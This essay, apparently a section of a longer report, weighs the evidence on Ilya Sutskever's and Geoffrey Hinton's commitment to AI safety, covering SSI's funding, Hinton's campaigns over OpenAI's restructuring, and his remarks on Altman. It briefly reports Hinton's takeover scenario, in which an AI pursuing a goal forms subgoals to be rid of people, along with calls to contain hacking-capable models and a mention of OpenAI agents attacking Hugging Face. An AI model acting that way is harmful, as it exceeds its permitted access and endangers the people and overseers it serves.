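Sutskever very probably still believes that advanced AI is dangerous, since he organised one project around that belief before the firing and another after it. There is much less evidence that he puts preventing harm ahead of building superintelligence himself, and the weekend of the firing may have revealed an existing preference for building it.

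### His company and his views by late 2026

Sutskever has rarely explained himself in public since leaving OpenAI. His fullest account is a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to 机器之心's summary of its main technical argument, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when laboratories made progress mostly by adding data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He thought that more scaling would still help but would not produce another leap like those of the previous decade, and that the field had to return to research. He saw the basic flaw in current models as their generalising far worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

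He connected this flaw to safety. An AI system that has learned human values in training might fail to apply them in new situations, so a method that improves generalisation might make a system safer as well as more capable. On a kinder reading of the deposition, he described SSI's purpose as a new kind of research and didn't mention safety because he may not have thought of the research and safety as separate. But better generalisation would also make AI much more powerful, so a person interested only in capability would have chosen the same problem.

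He also told Patel that he now thought it more important to release AI gradually. He argued that people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, so they need to see powerful AI in use before they can prepare for it. This was a real change, because he had founded SSI on the promise of releasing nothing until superintelligence was ready. He still saw an advantage, though, in working towards superintelligence without having to compete in the market.

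Sutskever's argument for gradual release is about safety, and it is sensible. If a company's first release is a superintelligence, society gets no practice with anything weaker. But gradual release also suits investors who want a product, and Altman's OpenAI had defended its own launches in the same way for years. Sutskever may have changed his mind because of the argument, or he may have found the argument more attractive as costs grew. He would say the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from the interview which is true.

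SSI's costs have grown. On 27 July 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia did not say how much it was investing, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) put SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion and noted that it had not released any notable models or papers.

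Nvidia and SSI said in a joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) that SSI had been working on "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence" and that Nvidia had invested after getting a rare look at the research. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he described the subject of the research as "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Nvidia sells chips and is a good judge of whether a method will use a lot of them, but its investment is not much of an endorsement of the safety work.

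Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had more than 50 employees and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI was less sheltered from commercial pressure than its founders had promised. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would release its first model by around the end of August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in the company, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important launch of the year, and many people guessed that it was Sutskever's.

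Experts quoted by Globes guessed that the model could keep learning after its training by changing its own internal settings as it read. They disagreed with the idea that SSI's main achievement was a safer model, and thought it "not at all certain" that the company had built one. A system that keeps learning would be awkward for a company named Safe Superintelligence, because it could change after its testers had approved it. All of this was speculation about a model that almost nobody had seen. As of early December 2026, SSI is not publicly known to have released it.

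## What the praise shows about Hinton's convictions on safety

Hinton had little to lose by praising the firing. He had left Google the year before, held no post at OpenAI, and had just won a prize that he would not lose over the remark. Sutskever, by contrast, lost his board seat, his closest working relationships and, in effect, his job over the firing.

Hinton's remark alone is weak evidence that he had convictions about safety. A scientist who put safety first might well have made it, but so might a teacher with no strong views on AI who was fond of a former student, or anyone who disliked Altman. The case for such convictions has to rest on what Hinton did before and afterwards.

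### Leaving Google

By his own account, Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to retire. "The main reason I left Google was because I was 75," he said in a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He added that he was making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. Safety explains the timing, because he wanted to speak freely at a conference at MIT. Others often describe his departure as a sacrifice for safety. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, writes that he retired to free himself from corporate constraints on what he could say.

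Google had encouraged Hinton to stay and work on AI safety, but he thought he would censor himself, because it felt wrong to damage a company while working for it. He could also afford to leave, because in ten years at Google he had earned enough to provide for a son with learning difficulties, which was his reason for joining at 65.

Hinton's resignation shows less than people think. He deserves some credit for rejecting the more flattering account of it, and he has not really retired since. In 2025 he described his main mission as warning people about AI, which means telling them that his own life's work may end in disaster.

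Hinton's reasons for worrying also predate Altman's firing by months, so he did not take up AI safety in order to side with his student. In his last months at Google he was trying to run language models on analog hardware to save energy, and he realized how much better digital systems are at sharing knowledge. Identical copies of a digital network can study different data and then average their connection strengths, so that each copy learns what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry perhaps 100 bits each. Around the same time, Google's PaLM system explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding.

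But Altman was warning about AI in 2023 too. That year, both men signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton differed from Altman in what he thought companies should give up.

### What he wanted companies to give up

Hinton's most specific demand is that AI companies devote about a third of their effort to safety. He made it on the day of the prize and repeated it in April 2025, when he told CBS News that safety's share of computing power should be "like a third". CBS asked the companies what their share was, and none gave a number.

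A company that raised safety's share of its computing power from 1% to 33% would have about a third less for everything else, including better models and paying customers. Hinton was asking companies to accept slower progress, even though he said the day he won the Nobel Prize that he had "never recommended slowing the advancement of AI", as Humber Et Cetera reports. He hadn't recommended it because he didn't think a slowdown was feasible.

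Hinton also wanted laws on AI safety. In August 2024 he joined Yoshua Bengio and two other professors in a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take extra precautions against catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, about a week before Hinton won the Nobel Prize.

At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton spent much of a short speech, printed by BetaKit, on the dangers of AI. He said there was now evidence that companies "motivated by short-term profits" would not put people's safety first when they built AI more intelligent than people. He named no company and did not say what the evidence was. But he was repeating a version of his complaint about Altman, this time in a prepared speech to an audience that included the Swedish royal family, which suggests that his October remark was more than a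 joke made while tired.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

Hinton then backed three attempts to stop or question OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business.

On 29 December 2024 the youth-led campaign group Encode filed a brief in *Musk v. Altman* as an outside party. It asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion, arguing that the company would lose its commitment to put humanity's interests first and would have to balance them against investors' interests. Hinton gave a supporting statement for the press release, Encode (2024). He said OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it tear all of this up "when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to other AI developers. Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the conversion in March 2025.

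This put Hinton on the same side as Musk, who was suing to stop the conversion. Six months later, Hinton said on the podcast that Musk had "no moral compass". He was apparently willing to help the cause of someone he thought badly of, which makes it less likely that he opposed OpenAI only because of whom he liked.

He next signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its organisers published it on 23 April 2025, according to Booth in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*. The full text is on the campaign's website, Not for Private Gain (2025). Its main argument is about who can enforce OpenAI's mission. At the time, OpenAI's directors owed a legal duty to the public, and the attorneys general could sue them for breaching it. Under the plan, the new company's directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and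 only shareholders could sue them over how they balanced profit against the public good.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain itself and to keep the nonprofit in control. They also wanted to preserve the limits on investors' profits, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and the charter's promise to help a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

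Some of their other requests read like a response to the events of November 2023. They wanted a board with its own staff and budget, most of whose members had no financial interest in the company. They also wanted managers to update directors regularly on anything that might conflict with the mission, and to answer directors' questions promptly and in detail. Toner and McCauley had complained that they could not get reliable information from Altman. Hinton was now asking for a board that could more easily supervise any chief executive.

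By the summer OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On 4 August 2025 Hinton and more than 100 others published a letter with seven questions about what that control would involve. They asked, for instance, whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission first and what would happen to the profit limits. Encode (2025) lists Toner among the signatories, so Hinton was now campaigning alongside one of the directors who had fired Altman.

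These letters are better evidence of Hinton's convictions on safety than the Nobel-day remark, even though signing a letter takes little effort and he signs many. They concern a legal rule that put safety ahead of profit, a priority that a general warning about AI leaves out. They also had nothing to do with defending Sutskever, who did not sign the April letter and owned a large stake in the company.

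### From warning to slowing down

In a December 2024 interview with Nobel Prize Outreach, Hinton gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people within four to 19 years. He called it crazy to say that everything would be fine and equally crazy to say that AI would inevitably take over. On the podcast in 2025, he put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10% to 20%, but said this was "just gut".

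Hinton has said that people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of them, so researchers have to find a way to build one that never wants to. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". He reasons that a mother is smarter than her baby, yet the baby largely controls her because she can't bear to hear it cry. The analogy is not yet a method, and he has acknowledged that nobody knows whether AI that doesn't want to take over is possible.

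Hinton's views on slowing down AI have changed. In June 2025 he still thought competition between companies and countries would prevent a slowdown. That October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By November 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He may always have wanted a slowdown and only later decided it was worth asking for. Either way, when he praised the firing in 2024, he was not publicly asking anyone to put safety before speed, except through the spending he demanded.

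Hinton kept up his campaign through the autumn of 2026. According to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September and warned that an AI system pursuing a goal might work out subgoals that lead it to want people gone. In October he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, Benčić (2026) reports in *Čuveni nobelovac*.

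Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that his 10% to 20% figure was not scientific. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works even if the number is rough, since a 5% chance would also keep most people off the bus. It is a weaker argument for giving up AI, because people who skip a bus can usually take another, while giving up AI would mean losing the enormous benefits Hinton expects it to bring in medicine and education. That month he and about 400 other scientists also called for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to log each failure to contain one.

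Hinton has said roughly the same thing about AI safety for more than three years, which makes his sincerity much harder to doubt than his estimates or remedies.

### What he has said about Altman and Sutskever since

In the 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said Sutskever had "a good moral compass". He said he didn't know Altman and declined to say whether Altman had one too. But he recalled that Altman used to say more or less that AI would probably kill everyone, and now said there wasn't much to worry about. Hinton suspected that the change came from "seeking after money" and not from seeking the truth. When the host suggested power, Hinton agreed that it was some combination of money and power.

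By November 2026 Hinton was much less cautious. He told Koopman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*, that Sutskever had a strong moral compass and was a brilliant scientist but was "not so strong on political manipulation", while Altman was "the exact opposite". He said he would have fired Altman too, though he joked that he would have waited until after a funding round. He also said it was particularly dangerous for a few American firms to control AI because of the character of people like Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and that he "wouldn't buy a used car from any of them".

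Sutskever's deposition and the trial both took place between these two interviews, and they did not soften Hinton's view of the firing. But his reason seems to have shifted. In 2024 he complained that Altman cared more about profits than safety. In 2026 his complaint was about manipulation and character, which is much closer to what Sutskever wrote in the memo.

The testimony is an obvious explanation for that shift, but Hinton is not known to have cited it. He had praised Sutskever's morals before the deposition, and he had other reasons to think worse of OpenAI by late 2026, including its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He may also have become blunter.

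The newer complaint is weaker evidence of a safety conviction, because people can distrust Altman without worrying about AI. But Hinton linked the two when he cited the executives' characters to explain why their control of AI was dangerous.

### Loyalty to a student

Perhaps Hinton was just defending someone he likes. He and Sutskever are old business partners and still have lunch together. He also gave Sutskever sole credit for a decision that took four votes, though he is usually suspicious of stories that credit one person. In December 2025 he complained that the media love to attribute everything to one person, which in science is "nearly always nonsense" (Sun, 2025, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*).

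Loyalty probably affects how Hinton judges Sutskever. When the podcast host asked whether Sutskever thought AI could be made safe, Hinton said he believed so, but that Sutskever wouldn't tell him how. He still called it "very reasonable" to have a lot of faith in Sutskever, citing AlexNet and GPT-2. Those achievements show that Sutskever is very good at making AI more capable, but not that he knows how to make it safe. Hinton asks other companies what share of their computing power goes to safety, but he is not known to have asked Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. The ban Hinton endorsed in October 2025 would have stopped the company from building the only product it was founded to make.

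But friendship doesn't seem to determine what Hinton thinks about AI risk. Yann LeCun, another friend and his former postdoctoral researcher, believes that people will always stay in control of AI, and Hinton publicly calls that position extreme. Hinton's campaign over OpenAI's structure didn't benefit Sutskever either. Loyalty is a good explanation for why he was proud of Sutskever and assumed he had acted for safety, but it can't explain the rest of Hinton's record.

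### Going easy on Google

The day after the prize, the Associated Press wrote in a story carried by ABC News that Hinton "stops short of criticizing his former employer". He may be applying his principles selectively if he criticizes OpenAI for chasing profits but not Google, which paid him for ten years.

Hinton does seem to judge Google more favorably than its rivals. When he left Google in 2023, he said it would be a lot more careful than Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). Two years later he still said that Google had behaved "very responsibly" in holding back its chatbots. His list of people he wouldn't buy a used car from included the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Meta but nobody from Google.

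However, he has criticised Google since the prize. In April 2025, CBS News reported that he was particularly disappointed that the company had reversed its position on military uses of AI. On the podcast he said that YouTube, which Google owns, feeds people more and more extreme material because it makes money that way, and that governments should regulate it. Neither criticism is about the risk he considers most serious. The military one may also be weaker now, because a reposted version of an NBC News report says that by May 2026 he had come to see a role for AI in military operations.

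Most of what Hinton has campaigned for would constrain Google as much as OpenAI. SB 1047 covered the largest developers, and he wants every company to spend a third of its effort on safety. The three actions he aimed at OpenAI alone concerned its promises as a nonprofit, and Google never made such promises.

Hinton also criticizes companies with a reputation for caution. In the NBC interview he said that competition and financial pressure were making Anthropic lose its focus on safety. In November 2026 he told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least warned people about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for continuing AI development in case China developed it first. So Hinton is probably too kind to Google when he talks about people and past conduct, but he hasn't exempted it from the rules he wants.

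### Praising an act that failed

Altman was back within five days, most of the directors who opposed him lost their seats, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part. If Hinton cares about safety because he wants to prevent a catastrophe, it is odd for him to be proud of a firing that left Altman more secure and the superalignment team without its most influential member.

Hinton appears to have praised the decision to fire Altman rather than its outcome, which would have been an odd thing to praise. He said he was proud of "the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman", and when asked why, he talked about Altman's priorities and not about anything the firing had achieved. He also told Koopman that he would have made the same decision, and his joke about the funding round was only about when to do it.

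The joke makes some sense. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares when the board fired Altman, so staff who were waiting to be paid had another reason to want him back. Hinton seems to accept that the board chose a bad time but still think it was right to fire him.

It is less certain whether he was praising Sutskever's aim. He explained in 2024 that "over time it turned out" that Altman cared less about safety than profits, which is a judgement made in hindsight. He could have meant that Sutskever acted to protect safety and later events proved him right, or only that Altman turned out to deserve being fired, which assumes nothing about Sutskever's motives. The first reading fits Hinton's belief that Sutskever is sincerely worried about AI, but Hinton could be proud of the failed attempt on either reading.

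Hinton judges his own career in much the same way. He says he would do the same research again, even though it may end badly. By that standard, a good decision can have a terrible result, so Hinton would have no reason to take back his praise just because Sutskever regrets the result.

But the standard excuses bad luck, not carelessness. Even without hindsight, Sutskever could have checked Murati's claims before the vote, and the board could have worked out how to explain its decision to the staff. Someone who thought Altman's leadership endangered the world had more reason than anyone to make sure the attempt to remove him worked, but Hinton has never publicly faulted his student for this carelessness.
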